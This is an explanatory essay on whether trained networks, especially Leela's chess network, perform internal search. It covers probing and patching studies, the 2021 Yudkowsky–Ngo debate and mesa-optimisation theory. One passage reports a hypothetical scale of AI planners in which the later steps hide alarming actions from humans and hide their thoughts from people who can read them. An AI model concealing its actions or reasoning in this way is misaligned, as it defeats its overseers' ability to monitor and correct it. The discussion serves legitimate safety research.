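# Does Deep Pattern Recognition Require Internal Search? Memorised Patterns, Planning and the Case of Chess Engines

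## The question, the terms and how a learned chess engine works

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. Nobody specifies how the trained network solves problems, and two very different methods could produce the same good answers. The network may store many learned patterns, each linking a familiar kind of situation to a suitable response, or it may internally compute the consequences of several choices and select the one with the best result. In 2021 the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo disputed whether large learned systems hold only shallow, memorised patterns, and whether getting much better at hard problems requires them to contain parts that search and plan.

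Chess is a good place to test this because the task is narrow: given a board, choose a move. Engines stronger than any human can check the answer in a great many positions. People have also written chess programs by hand for decades, so researchers know what reasoning ahead in chess involves and can look for it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) give this as their reason for choosing chess in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, and they found signs of look-ahead. Most usefully, the strongest learned engines combine a network with a separate, hand-written search program that calls the network many times, so anyone can switch off the search program and study the network alone.

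The same researchers warn that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. If so, finding it in a chess network is only weak evidence about networks trained on other tasks, but failing to find it would count heavily against the view that hard problems force networks to look ahead.

### Five ways to find the same move

In one of their puzzles, White can move a knight to g6 (column g, row 6), where Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. The capture takes that pawn off the h-file, the column where the black king stands, so White's rook can move from d4 to h4 and give checkmate. No other first move wins. A system could find "knight to g6" in at least five ways.

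The engine could have looked the position up in a table that only stores boards with their moves. Chess engines do use such tables. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, took its first moves from an opening book and its last ones from a table of perfect play for all positions with six pieces or fewer, and some with seven. A change that does not affect the best move, such as shifting an idle pawn on the far side of the board, would expose a lookup table, because the table has no entry for the new board and returns no move. New boards arise so quickly in chess that memorising whole boards cannot explain strong play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports on networks trained on positions from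 10 million games, and only 1.33 per cent of the starting boards in its set of 10,000 test puzzles had appeared in the training data.

A heuristic scores or suggests an answer from features of the current board, without working out consequences. The Stockfish of 2016 gave points for material, pawn structure, king safety and many other features, multiplied each by a weight and added them up. A crude heuristic of this kind would reject knight to g6 because the move gives a knight away, but a finer one would find it. A commenter on Jenner's 2024 forum post, which shares the paper's title, suggested that knight to g6 is often the right move when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers its escape square, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file. A network could store that as a single pattern that implicitly accounts for three moves of play, without ever representing the capture or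 the mate.

Look-ahead means using a representation of future moves or positions to choose the present move, even if the system considers only one line. In the puzzle, a system using look-ahead represents the knight move, the capture and the rook move, and plays the knight move because the line ends in mate. A small change that ruins the line can distinguish look-ahead from a heuristic. If a pawn is added on h6, between the rook's destination and the king, the knight can still jump and the rook can still reach the h-file, but the line no longer ends in mate. A system using look-ahead will then reject the sacrifice, while a heuristic that ignores h6 will still recommend it.

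No single test of this sort settles the matter, because a richer heuristic can always include another condition, such as "and the h-file is clear". Better evidence would be that the network answers correctly across a wider range of changes than a set of special cases could plausibly cover, or that it represents the later moves internally and its output depends on that representation.

Search generates several candidates, evaluates each by its consequences and chooses by comparing them. In this position, it would follow the knight sacrifice and other moves, such as the immediate rook move to h4 and a quiet retreat, and then rank the results. In the post, Jenner distinguishes search from look-ahead with the example of a network that could follow one promising line and, if the line turned out badly, fall back by rule of thumb on a safe-looking alternative. This is arguably look-ahead without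 search. To establish search, an experimenter would want to find that the network represents at least two continuations from the same board, and that its choice changes when the rejected line is made to look better while the chosen line is left unchanged.

A planner with a general world model can predict the results of many kinds of action and use those predictions for different goals. The method it would use to find knight to g6 would also let it prolong the game for a beginner's benefit or lose on purpose. A chess search handles only chess moves, and the aim of winning may be spread through all its heuristics rather than represented separately. Jenner describes the general planner's search as retargetable, with a "goal slot" whose contents an outsider could in principle replace, and thinks the chess network is quite unlikely to contain one. The evidence for such a planner would be a network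 that competently pursues a new goal after a small internal edit and can also solve problems outside chess.

Look-ahead, search and planning are all ways of choosing an action based on the outcome it leads to. Writers in this debate call this consequentialist reasoning, in a sense unrelated to the ethical theory of consequentialism.

### The network and the search around it

Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997 with hand-made heuristics and a very fast search, and conventional engines used the same approach for two decades. AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2017, began from random play with no chess knowledge except the rules. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source project that rebuilt AlphaZero's design and improved on it. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that versions of Leela with their network design defeated Stockfish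 in several online engine tournaments.

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces a policy and a value. The policy assigns a probability to each legal move. The value estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Leela's network instead gives separate probabilities for a win, draw and loss. People often speak of a policy network and a value network, but in both systems the two outputs share most of one network, and a single run from input to output, called a forward pass, produces both.

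A hand-written program uses the network to perform Monte Carlo tree search. For every move in every position it has reached, the program stores a prior P (the policy's probability for the move), a visit count n, and an average Q of the values found below the move so far. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the highest-scoring move at each step until it reaches a new position. The program runs the network once on that position to get its value and priors. It then carries the value back up the path and updates the averages, flipping the sign at each step because what is good for White is bad for Black. Checkmates and draws need no estimate, since the rules fix their value.

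The score that steers each step, in the form that Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, set out, is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where N is the number of visits to all moves from that position together and c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. The Q term favours moves that have gone well. The other term favours moves that the policy likes and the search has so far neglected, and it shrinks as a move collects visits.

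To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 16 visits from a position with three candidate moves, so √N is 4.

| Move | Prior P | Visits n | Average value Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a solid developing move | 0.70 | 12 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.70 × 4 / 13 = 0.32 | 0.42 |
| B, the knight sacrifice | 0.10 | 3 | 0.45 | 1.5 × 0.10 × 4 / 4 = 0.15 | 0.60 |
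| C, a retreat | 0.20 | 1 | −0.30 | 1.5 × 0.20 × 4 / 2 = 0.60 | 0.30 |

B has the highest score, so the search explores it next, although the policy gave it the lowest probability of the three. Its average of 0.45 could have come from three visits with different values. On the first, the network evaluated the board after the knight move at 0.10. On the second, it evaluated the board after the capture at 0.25. The third visit reached the rook move, which is mate and counts as exactly 1. The policy had underrated the sacrifice, and three visits were enough to reveal this. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

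In this arrangement, good recognition already replaces a great deal of search. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero searched about 80 thousand positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games between them. The researchers credit the network with steering the search towards the most promising lines. They also suggest that averaging helps, because a learned evaluation's odd mistakes tend to cancel out over a large tree, whereas the conventional method of always backing up the best reply carries the largest mistakes to the top.

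### Training a recogniser on the results of a search

The network learns from games that the engine plays against itself. In AlphaZero's chess training, which ran to 44 million games, each move came from a search of 800 simulations. The program chose moves in proportion to their visits, with some random noise added to the priors so that unlikely moves got a chance. Each finished game then supplied two lessons for every position in it. The value output should have predicted the result z, and the policy output p should have matched π, the share of visits that each move received. Training reduces the sum

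(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights.

If the sacrifice has 760 of the 800 visits, the developing move 32 and the retreat 8, dividing by 800 gives training targets of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The policy had assigned them 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20. The policy part of the sum is therefore 2.22, and it would fall to 0.22 if the policy matched the target exactly, so training sharply raises the probability of the sacrifice. When a similar board next appears, the network should favour the knight sacrifice before any search. The search then starts from better priors, reaches deeper positions with the same effort and produces a better training target.

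Grill and colleagues show that the visit shares approximate the distribution over moves that maximises average Q minus a penalty for departing from the policy's own probabilities. The penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the target stays close to the network's original probabilities when there are few simulations and follows the search results when there are many. If a small search never visits an unlikely move, the target contains no new information about it, even if the move is strong.

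People call this amortised search. A slow search finds good answers during training, and the network learns to give similar answers in one pass. Amortised search does not require self-play. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in their positions for 50 milliseconds each, which produced 15.3 billion values and would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. They then trained networks to predict those values directly. Leela's developers have also separated search from training. Monroe and colleagues trained new networks on a fixed store of games from an earlier run, in which the engine ran 600 search steps for each move. In early experiments, the kind of network that had guided the search in the training games made almost no difference to the new network's strength. They conclude that the strength of the teacher, meaning the network and search together, matters far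 more than the kind of network it uses.

The training target specifies only what the network should output. Ruoss and colleagues argue that since memorising boards cannot explain their results, a transformer must have learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. They are right about the outputs, but this doesn't show that the network computes them by anything like a search, because a sufficiently fine set of heuristics would produce the same low error. The network might have learned Stockfish's method, shortcuts to the same results, or some of each.

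### What Leela's network looks like inside

Earlier networks of this type were convolutional, meaning that each layer combined information from neighbouring squares. That suits Go better than chess, where a queen can act across the whole board in one move. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, argue for the transformer for this reason. In a transformer, the design also used in language models, any square can exchange information directly with any other.

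A language model splits text into tokens, roughly words or parts of words. Leela's transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Each square starts with a list of numbers that record which piece stands there, general facts such as castling rights, and a code for which squares a piece could reach from it. The network turns each list into 768 numbers, then revises all 64 lists layer by layer. Researchers call these numbers activations.

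In each layer, attention moves information between squares, and then a small network processes each square's list separately. Attention is divided among 24 heads that work in parallel. For each pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information flows from one to the other, so each head has 64 × 64, or 4,096, weights on a given board. One head might mostly connect squares a knight's move apart. After the last layer, the policy scores each move using only the lists for the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. Researchers looking for a future rook move to h4 therefore begin with what the network stores on h4.

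The most studied version has 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues give its size as 109 million adjustable numbers, as does Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, put it at about 95 million. The network learned from search results produced by an earlier model. A search program can loop until its time runs out, but a forward pass has no loop, so any looking ahead this network does must fit into 15 rounds of exchange between squares, each covering the whole board at once.

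### Probes, patching and ablation

Researchers use three main methods to find out what such a network computes. All three appear throughout the evidence, and each can mislead in a different way.

A probe is a small model trained to read one piece of information out of the activations. To find out whether the network represents the rook move in advance, an experimenter runs it on thousands of puzzles, records the activations and labels each case with the later move from the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. The experimenter then trains the probe on some of the puzzles and tests it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple model can extract. This does not show that the network uses the information. It also does not show that the network computed it, since the probe might be working out the answer from basic facts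 about the board. Jenner and colleagues guard against this second possibility by training the same probe on a copy of the network with random numbers in place of the learned ones. A probe's failure proves little because, as Jenner points out in the post, a linear probe depends heavily on how the experimenter encodes a future board, and it is unclear what to look for when several futures are plausible.

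Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information stored in a particular part of its activations. The experimenter takes a puzzle and a slightly altered copy in which the winning move no longer works, and runs the network on both. The experimenter then runs the original puzzle again, but overwrites one part of the activations, such as those for a single square in a single layer, with the values from the altered copy. If the network's confidence in the right move falls sharply, the output depended on something stored there. Researchers usually measure the fall in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right move. A fall of 1 takes a probability of 50 per cent down to 27.

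The altered board must be chosen carefully, because if the two boards differ a lot, nearly every part of the network will seem to matter. Jenner and colleagues therefore generate a few hundred small changes per puzzle and filter them with a much weaker network. They keep changes that cut the strong network's probability for the former best move below 10 per cent but barely affect the weak network's output. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6, where it blocks the rook's mate but leaves the sacrifice looking as tempting as before. Even a well-chosen patch shows only where important information is located, not what it is. A strong effect on h4 would be consistent with look-ahead, but a memorised pattern that includes h4 could also produce some effect there.

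Ablation removes part of a network, usually by setting it to zero, to see how its play changes. In one experiment, Jenner and colleagues delete the single attention weight that links the landing squares of two moves in a line, and for comparison they delete the other 4,095 weights in the same head. The comparison is essential because zeros can put a network into a state that never arose in training, and it may then play badly for reasons unrelated to the part's normal function. Ablation can also miss a part's role if other parts supply the same information, because deleting it may then do no visible harm.

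All three methods require the experimenter to know beforehand which future moves to look for. This is easy when a puzzle has one forced winning line. Jenner and colleagues keep only puzzles that the network solves, because when it fails, the experimenter can't tell which line, if any, it was following. Such puzzles are useful for detecting look-ahead but much less suited to showing search, which would require evidence that the network also evaluates lines it then rejects.

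## The 2021 exchange over memorised patterns and deep problem-solving

The dispute grew out of a September 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky about how hard it would be to control very capable AI. They debated in chat channels that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had opened for them, and Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. Ngo hoped that people could build systems that understand the world much better than humans do but have little drive to act in it, and then use them to work on the safety problem. He pointed to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. It could do a range of reasoning tasks and showed few signs of pursuing goals.

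Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was a complicated case. He described it as an interaction between huge numbers of "memorized shallow patterns", and suspected that its training had not reached "sufficiently deep problem-solving patterns". He saw a lack of depth where Ngo saw a lack of agency. He asked readers not to present anything he said as his main argument, because he was responding to Ngo's particular doubts and would have said different things to someone else.

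### Red cars, blue cars and coherence

Yudkowsky used an analogy with cars to explain why skills might come bundled together. He argued that it is hard to build a system that drives red cars very well without bringing it within a few small changes of driving blue cars very well. The two tasks have so much in common that gradient descent, which trains a network through repeated small adjustments, will find patterns for driving red cars that also work for blue ones. A designer could train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability, even if it had never driven one.

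Everyone agrees about paint, but not about which other tasks are related in the same way. Yudkowsky's candidates were very different from one another: proving theorems, chipping flint handaxes and manipulating people. His evidence was that humans do all three with brains that evolved for only some of them. People have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. Chess engines are an obvious counterexample, since they play better than any human and can do nothing else. When Ngo observed that AI already beat humans at quite a few tasks without any general ability to search, Yudkowsky agreed at once. The analogy therefore needs a further argument to show when one skill will come with others.

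Ngo asked him why training should favour general reasoners over other systems that score equally well. He answered that some problems are hard because they contain many subproblems, and that it is often easier to find overlapping patterns that work across all the subproblems than to find a separate solution for each. Most ways of searching for a solution will therefore find the shared patterns first. For example, a chess network could learn one set of patterns for each kind of mating attack and another for pawn races, or it could learn a single procedure for following forced lines that works in all of these positions.

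Yudkowsky limited this claim in two ways. He called it a default, and corrected Ngo for writing that a capable AI "will need to" search in a general way, because very little is necessary in every mind that someone could build. He also suspected that even large amounts of gradient descent on large transformers would not produce such patterns, so in 2021 he thought that the biggest networks probably did not contain a planner.

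A system that is shallow in Yudkowsky's sense can still search. He thought that a "shallow mind" might prove a famous open conjecture in mathematics by combining a very wide memory for proof patterns with a very deep search. In a later conversation with Ngo, he judged that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had probably thought in a deeper way than Deep Blue, although Deep Blue relied on searching at enormous speed. Depth is about how widely a learned pattern applies and search is about comparing consequences, so a system can have either without the other.

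Yudkowsky calls the property that deep patterns share "coherence". Suppose a trader pays five apples for an item on Monday, exchanges it for two oranges on Tuesday and then swaps the oranges for four apples. Each trade may look sensible, but together they lose an apple. Training that penalises such losses makes the trader's separate habits fit together. In the second September conversation, Yudkowsky compared the result to a laser, in which the photons line up although no mechanism enforces the alignment at every point. He also compared it to a long arithmetical argument, which reaches a true conclusion about numbers because each step is valid, although nobody checked the conclusion against every number. On this account, a trained system does not have to search for coherence while it works, because training has already built it into the parts.

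Soares applied the laser image to plans. He expected a detailed plan for a very hard task, if extracted from a language model like GPT-3, to ignore circumstances, call for impossible actions and include steps that undid one another. A successful plan has to keep correcting course towards one target, and Soares took this to be what Yudkowsky meant by calling a plan consequentialist.

In his third conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo doubted that coherence would carry over so easily. He argued that evolution had fitted human goal-seeking to a particular environment, and he expected it to work elsewhere only if the new environment was very similar or if people could reflect on their own goals. Yudkowsky answered that the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple, and that simple structures carry over to very different conditions. His example was that people went to the moon even though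 evolution had shaped them to run around the savannah.

Ngo then asked for a successful prediction that nobody would have made without this theory. Yudkowsky's example was that people want some things more than others, think some outcomes are more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. He also predicted that a large network, trained until it solves many novel problems, will tend to do roughly the same. Ngo thought the claim about people was too close to common sense to count for much. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two big examples of general problem-solving to check against, natural selection and humans, and that he would rather reason from two than give up.

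Ngo's doubt seems justified on the question of internal search. People do weigh outcomes by likelihood and value, but they could do this by explicitly comparing possible futures or through many well-trained habits, and the theory is consistent with both.

### The cat and the visual cortex

In the second conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo gave the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see, as an example of powerful thinking without search. He said it does something very impressive in humans and many other animals, and that he would call this pattern recognition rather than "searching for high-scoring results". Yudkowsky agreed, and added that it was no coincidence that no animal consists entirely of visual cortex. Other parts of a cat must find movements that will catch the mouse, so the whole animal may run a search even if its visual cortex runs no obvious one.

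Yudkowsky then qualified his agreement. He suggested that further along in visual processing, around the temporal lobes, the brain might be searching for a plausible hypothesis about what produced the image. People sometimes do this consciously. Someone who sees a dark figure in a hallway may think of a burglar, notice that it has no feet and decide it is a coat. If the brain also does this automatically, recognition itself involves something close to search, in which the brain evaluates candidates and chooses one, although the candidates are explanations rather than actions. Yudkowsky was tentative about this, and thought that a monkey's temporal cortex might well do nothing of the kind at a low level. He also thought that any such process in the visual cortex was probably local and limited to vision.

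Ngo suggested that most of the cat's consequentialism, the part that picks actions for their outcomes, must lie between recognising the mouse and moving the muscles. Yudkowsky declined to locate it so precisely. As far as he knew, cats do not imagine plans across many domains. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, small adjustments occur all over its brain, and the adjusted parts later look up a response. None of these lookups need involve search at the time, but they are all directed towards catching the mouse because earlier successes and failures shaped them. To the extent that failing to catch a mouse does not alter the visual cortex, the visual cortex lies outside this feedback loop. Humans have such lookups too, but also search more explicitly, which Yudkowsky thought was part of why humans have spaceships and cats do not.

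AlphaZero's network fits this description of the cat rather well. Having been trained on search results, it calls up a response to each board, and these responses could all point towards winning even if the network never compared two possible futures. Yudkowsky's account therefore allows for a strong chess network made only of heuristics. He also warned that someone could inspect every neuron for consequentialism, find none and wrongly conclude that the whole system had none. That is a fair warning for anyone studying a network's parts, but it also means that failing to find search inside a chess network would not count against his account of the cat.

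Ngo's example of writing a poem line by line showed that he and Yudkowsky meant different things by "search". Ngo might plan only a few words ahead and consider only a couple of options, yet the finished poem could be highly optimised. He took search to mean considering many possibilities. He connected this with a distinction that the AI safety researcher Abram Demski had drawn between selection and control. In Ngo's use, selection chooses among many possibilities, while control steers one course of events as it unfolds. He asked whether Yudkowsky also counted control, such as a footballer dribbling a ball down the field, as search.

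Yudkowsky did not respond to the footballer example. He asked Ngo to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that does not think at all but always produces outputs that lead to more paperclips. He said the danger comes from a search being strong and effective, whatever its details. Earlier, he had inferred that something inside a person was "effectively searching" for movements that end in food, because the person got food in two different environments. Yudkowsky was defining search by its results. Only Ngo's definition, which is based on method, gives a researcher something to look for inside a network.

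In the later conversation, they had a similar disagreement about scientific discovery. Ngo described two pictures, one in which scientists work very deliberately towards their results, and another in which flashes of insight come from pattern-matching that has little to do with its practical consequences. Yudkowsky called the first picture true and the second false. He said that people who have flashes of insight were looking in non-random places, and that if intuition led them there, past success and failure had trained it. Ngo replied with the analogy of a coach, who decides what to practise, and a player, who performs almost entirely by trained intuition. Both descriptions could fit the same brain, with a little deliberate planning directing a great deal of recognition.

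### Gradual deepening or a sudden change

Later in September, Ngo wrote out his own position. Chess had once seemed the height of human reasoning, he wrote, but an algorithm that is essentially useless for real-world tasks had mastered it. Go needed more flexible learning, but the systems that beat humans at it were nowhere near generalising to anything else, and he thought the same of the systems for StarCraft, Dota and protein folding. He expected this pattern to continue until AI was superhuman at theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

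This is good evidence that great skill does not require generality, but not much evidence about whether it requires search. Deep Blue and AlphaGo both searched heavily and were still useless at other tasks.

Ngo also saw memorising patterns and general intelligence as points on a continuous spectrum, not as different in kind. In his account, a system that stores more and more patterns has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. When the patterns come from the real world, this gradually builds up a model of the world. He thought this view fitted the success of deep learning better than Yudkowsky's did, but admitted that he had come to it after the fact and had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared.

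Yudkowsky accepted the point about abstraction but denied that it guaranteed anything about GPT-like designs. He argued that they might stop deepening before they reached human depth, just as designs before the transformer had struggled with patterns that transformers could learn. Both men allowed that storing patterns can turn into understanding them, so their remaining disagreement was over whether the current method would get far enough.

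Ngo expected Yudkowsky to cite the gap between chimpanzees and humans as an example of a sharp change in how a mind works. Ngo himself attributed the gap to humans' bigger brains, some small adaptations that make them better at learning from one another, and a rich culture to grow up in. He thought a major new algorithm was unlikely because the two species separated too recently and their brains are too alike. Yudkowsky answered that he had a more detailed picture of what GPT-like systems lacked, but would not describe it because a correct description would help people build dangerous AI. That may be a good reason to withhold it, but readers cannot check this part of his case.

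Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was summarising the debate for his *Alignment Newsletter*, was among those who took positions close to Ngo's. He agreed with Yudkowsky that plans with a very large impact require consequentialist reasoning. In their conversation, however, he said he expected heuristics to become smoothly less shallow until they amounted to such reasoning, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Yudkowsky's example did involve thresholds. He imagined a scaled-up version of MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model of a game and searches within it. In his scenario, practice on video games pushes the system's planning over one threshold, and solving many kinds of task pushes its ability to unify knowledge over another. Eventually it makes plans about the people who wrote its training text, much as it once made plans about the enemies in a Super Mario game.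 Shah thought this would happen eventually, but perhaps not so quickly.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, described a more radical view in a written exchange with Yudkowsky. He attributed it to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, though the wording is Tallinn's. Tallinn expected Amodei to deny any difference in kind between shallow pattern-matching and a "core of reasoning". On this view, there is pattern-matching at every level of abstraction, and GPT lacks only power. Yudkowsky declined to argue the specifics, but told Ngo that GPT-3 was some evidence for Amodei's viewpoint, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of it.

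Soares, who shared much of Yudkowsky's view, expected a "phase shift" between systems that memorise shallow patterns and those that make laser-like plans. In the third conversation, he suggested to Ngo and Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's model ruled out a long half-capable period between the two. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that he expected a sudden change but that his theory did not strictly require one, so he would have no right to complain if such a period came.

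### Five steps from repetition to reflection

The written exchange between Tallinn and Yudkowsky connected this talk of depth to real algorithms most clearly. Tallinn wanted to know, in terms a programmer could use, how a system might go from scheming openly to hiding its schemes. Yudkowsky proposed a scale of five steps, and Tallinn tried to translate each into a known kind of program.

| Step | Yudkowsky's description | Tallinn's translation |
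|---|---|---|
| 1 | A "pseudo-consequentialist" without imagination, which only repeats behaviour that worked before | Model-free reinforcement learning |
| 2 | An imaginative consequentialist, which finds very new actions that will work for reasons it has never seen play out | Monte Carlo tree search on a world model |
| 3 | The same with long time horizons, so that its plans span more than one round of a game | A deep enough tree search that keeps its state between rounds |
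| 4 | A planner that has worked out that humans exist and hides actions that would alarm them | Tree search with a world model that includes humans in enough detail |
| 5 | A reflective planner that also hides its thoughts from people who can read them | None that Tallinn could write |

Model-free reinforcement learning trains a system to repeat whatever earned rewards, without a model that predicts the results of its actions. A world model makes such predictions, so a system can use it to search through possible actions before taking any. Yudkowsky accepted the translation of step 2 and named MuZero as an example, though he said it did not seem to generalise its models much. He thought the sharpest changes were between steps 1 and 2 and between steps 4 and 5.

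For chess, the important change is from step 1 to step 2. A complete engine such as AlphaZero is at step 2, because its search program tries out moves using the rules of the game. Whether the network itself has anything of step 2 inside it is a separate question, and the scale is awkward here because it combines imagination with the ability to generalise. Step 1 is supposed to lack both, but a chess network has to generalise constantly and might do so without imagining any future moves. MuZero, by contrast, has plenty of imagination but generalises little, as Yudkowsky described it.

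Yudkowsky also argued that step 2 becomes unavoidable for a system that designs molecular machines. Such a system would need imagination, he thought, because nobody can simulate that domain perfectly and train on a trillion simulated attempts. The rules of chess, by contrast, give a perfect simulation that takes very little computation, so an engine can practise on millions of games. By this reasoning, trained reactions should achieve a great deal in chess. Jenner and colleagues, however, suspected that look-ahead is unusually useful in chess. Both may be right, because easy practice makes look-ahead less necessary while the forced lines of chess make it more useful.

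### What each side predicted

Ngo kept looking for tests on which he and Yudkowsky would expect different results, but they found few. In the first conversation, Yudkowsky proposed recognising shallow learning by showing the system an example mildly outside its training data and watching it fail, and Ngo roughly agreed. Yudkowsky would have liked to predict that GPT-4 might learn to answer "27 * 18" and still fail to find the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle. He conceded that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown the two problems to be close together for such systems.

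Ngo gave the example of an AI scientist trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It might reason very well over such periods but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nothing had trained its long-term memory. Yudkowsky answered with Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, had trained on sequences of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by this tenfold extension, but said a hundredfold one would have surprised him a little. Yudkowsky said it would not have surprised him.

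In his best-known prediction, Yudkowsky suspected that "Stack More Layers", his term for making the same kind of network larger and training it for longer, would not be enough to produce a GPT-6 with truly general intelligence. One of his reasons was that MuZero can search more deeply when given more computing time, whereas GPT-3 had no equivalent way to use it. In his later conversation with Ngo, he was fairly sure that GPT-4 would not write correct and reasonable scientific papers, and mostly expected the same of a GPT-5 with the same design. He was less sure what people might do with shallow systems in five years, and could not absolutely rule out a skilled scientist that had 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour.

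He added that such forecasts are hard because nobody knows in advance how deep a task is. He recalled that in 2014 most people would have expected self-driving cars to arrive before a champion Go program. When an AI unexpectedly succeeds, either AI has become deeper or the task was shallower than it looked, and Yudkowsky read GPT-3 as some evidence of each. That is a reasonable way to update, but it makes his claim that hard tasks require depth difficult to test by results alone, because anyone can respond to a success by deciding that the task was shallow after all. To prevent this, someone would have to measure depth separately, by testing how far the skill extends or by examining how the system works.

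The same problem undermined a proposed test of scientific ability. Ngo predicted that AI would do research better than people of low intelligence before it became fully general, but Yudkowsky suspected that it would not. Ngo suggested giving people an economics textbook for a month and then comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that the comparison would be unfair to the humans because GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He granted that a successor might debate a professor competently, using points it had read online, and still be unable to do any science.

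Their most concrete predictions were about mathematics. "Human math is very much about goals", Yudkowsky said in the first conversation, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He thought the inscrutable parts of a machine mathematician might work much like GPT-3, but the system would still need an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct the search. Such a system might become superhuman at formal proofs without becoming an agent. He also told Ngo he found it plausible that an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before AI ended the world.

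In his later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo predicted in advance that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", though with some new techniques. Yudkowsky also sensed that mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go, so a strong theorem-prover would not show which of them was right. A network that proved hard theorems with no outer program directing it would be evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction about the framework, but it would not show whether the network had learned to direct a search itself or to manage without one.

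## Theoretical reasons to expect or doubt that training produces search

Yudkowsky expected training to find shared procedures because they are easier to find than a separate answer to every subproblem. Other researchers have argued for and against this idea precisely enough that their arguments can be applied to a chess network before anyone looks inside it.

### Too many positions to memorise

The simplest argument is that Leela's network is too small to be a lookup table. Such a table needs at least one entry for each legal chess position, and there are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ of them. Tromp reached this estimate in 2021 by sampling 2 million random positions and, with other people's help, finding for each one either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game does (*The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*). Leela's network has about 109 million adjustable numbers, which leaves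 more than 10³⁶ positions for each number.

The argument holds even without the astronomical figure. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 270 million parameters and learned from 15.3 billion move values, each sorted into one of 128 grades. Storing each grade separately would take seven bits, or about 107 billion bits in total. At 32 bits each, the parameters hold under 9 billion bits, so the network could not have stored even its training answers separately.

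This shows only that the network compresses what it learned. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. These values can score all 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ chess positions without looking ahead. To conclude that the network searches, one must also argue that search is the best way to compress good chess.

### A short procedure in place of many rules

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made that argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This depends on how the system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. If training produces a network that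 is itself an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" assumes that some tasks require very complicated behaviour and that training tends to favour simple solutions. A search procedure can be a short description of complicated behaviour, so training should tend to find one. In a long maze, for example, a list of every turn takes a lot of space, while a general method for solving mazes takes little. A training process that strongly favoured short descriptions might therefore find the general method even if it only ever used one maze. The paper also presents Go, chess and shogi as suited to this kind of compression, since one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works well from every position.

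A search program is short, however, because it contains a loop, which lets a few lines of code run millions of times. Leela's network has 15 layers with separate weights and no loop. To look one half-move (one player's turn) further ahead, it may need another copy of the same machinery in a later layer, and each copy makes the network's description longer. Hubinger and colleagues found it more plausible that the shortest program for a task would be an optimiser than that ordinary training would produce one.

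Search still needs heuristics to evaluate the positions at the ends of the lines. In AlphaZero, the network provides these evaluations, and it holds nearly everything the engine has learned. Compression therefore favours look-ahead mainly in tactics, where a few rules about how pieces move and capture combine in an enormous number of ways. It offers much less reason to expect look-ahead in quiet positions, where a player has to judge whether a pawn structure is sound.

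### When training might find an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues also asked which tasks and training methods would make a mesa-optimiser likely. Their main condition is diversity, which they illustrate with a small model. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend, and the task comes in N varieties that each require a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of optimisation for itself costs f(x). Training spreads the rest across the N varieties, while the network can spend all of its x bits on the one in front of it. Each variety therefore receives

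(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training should choose the x that makes this largest. To see the effect with invented numbers, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be x².

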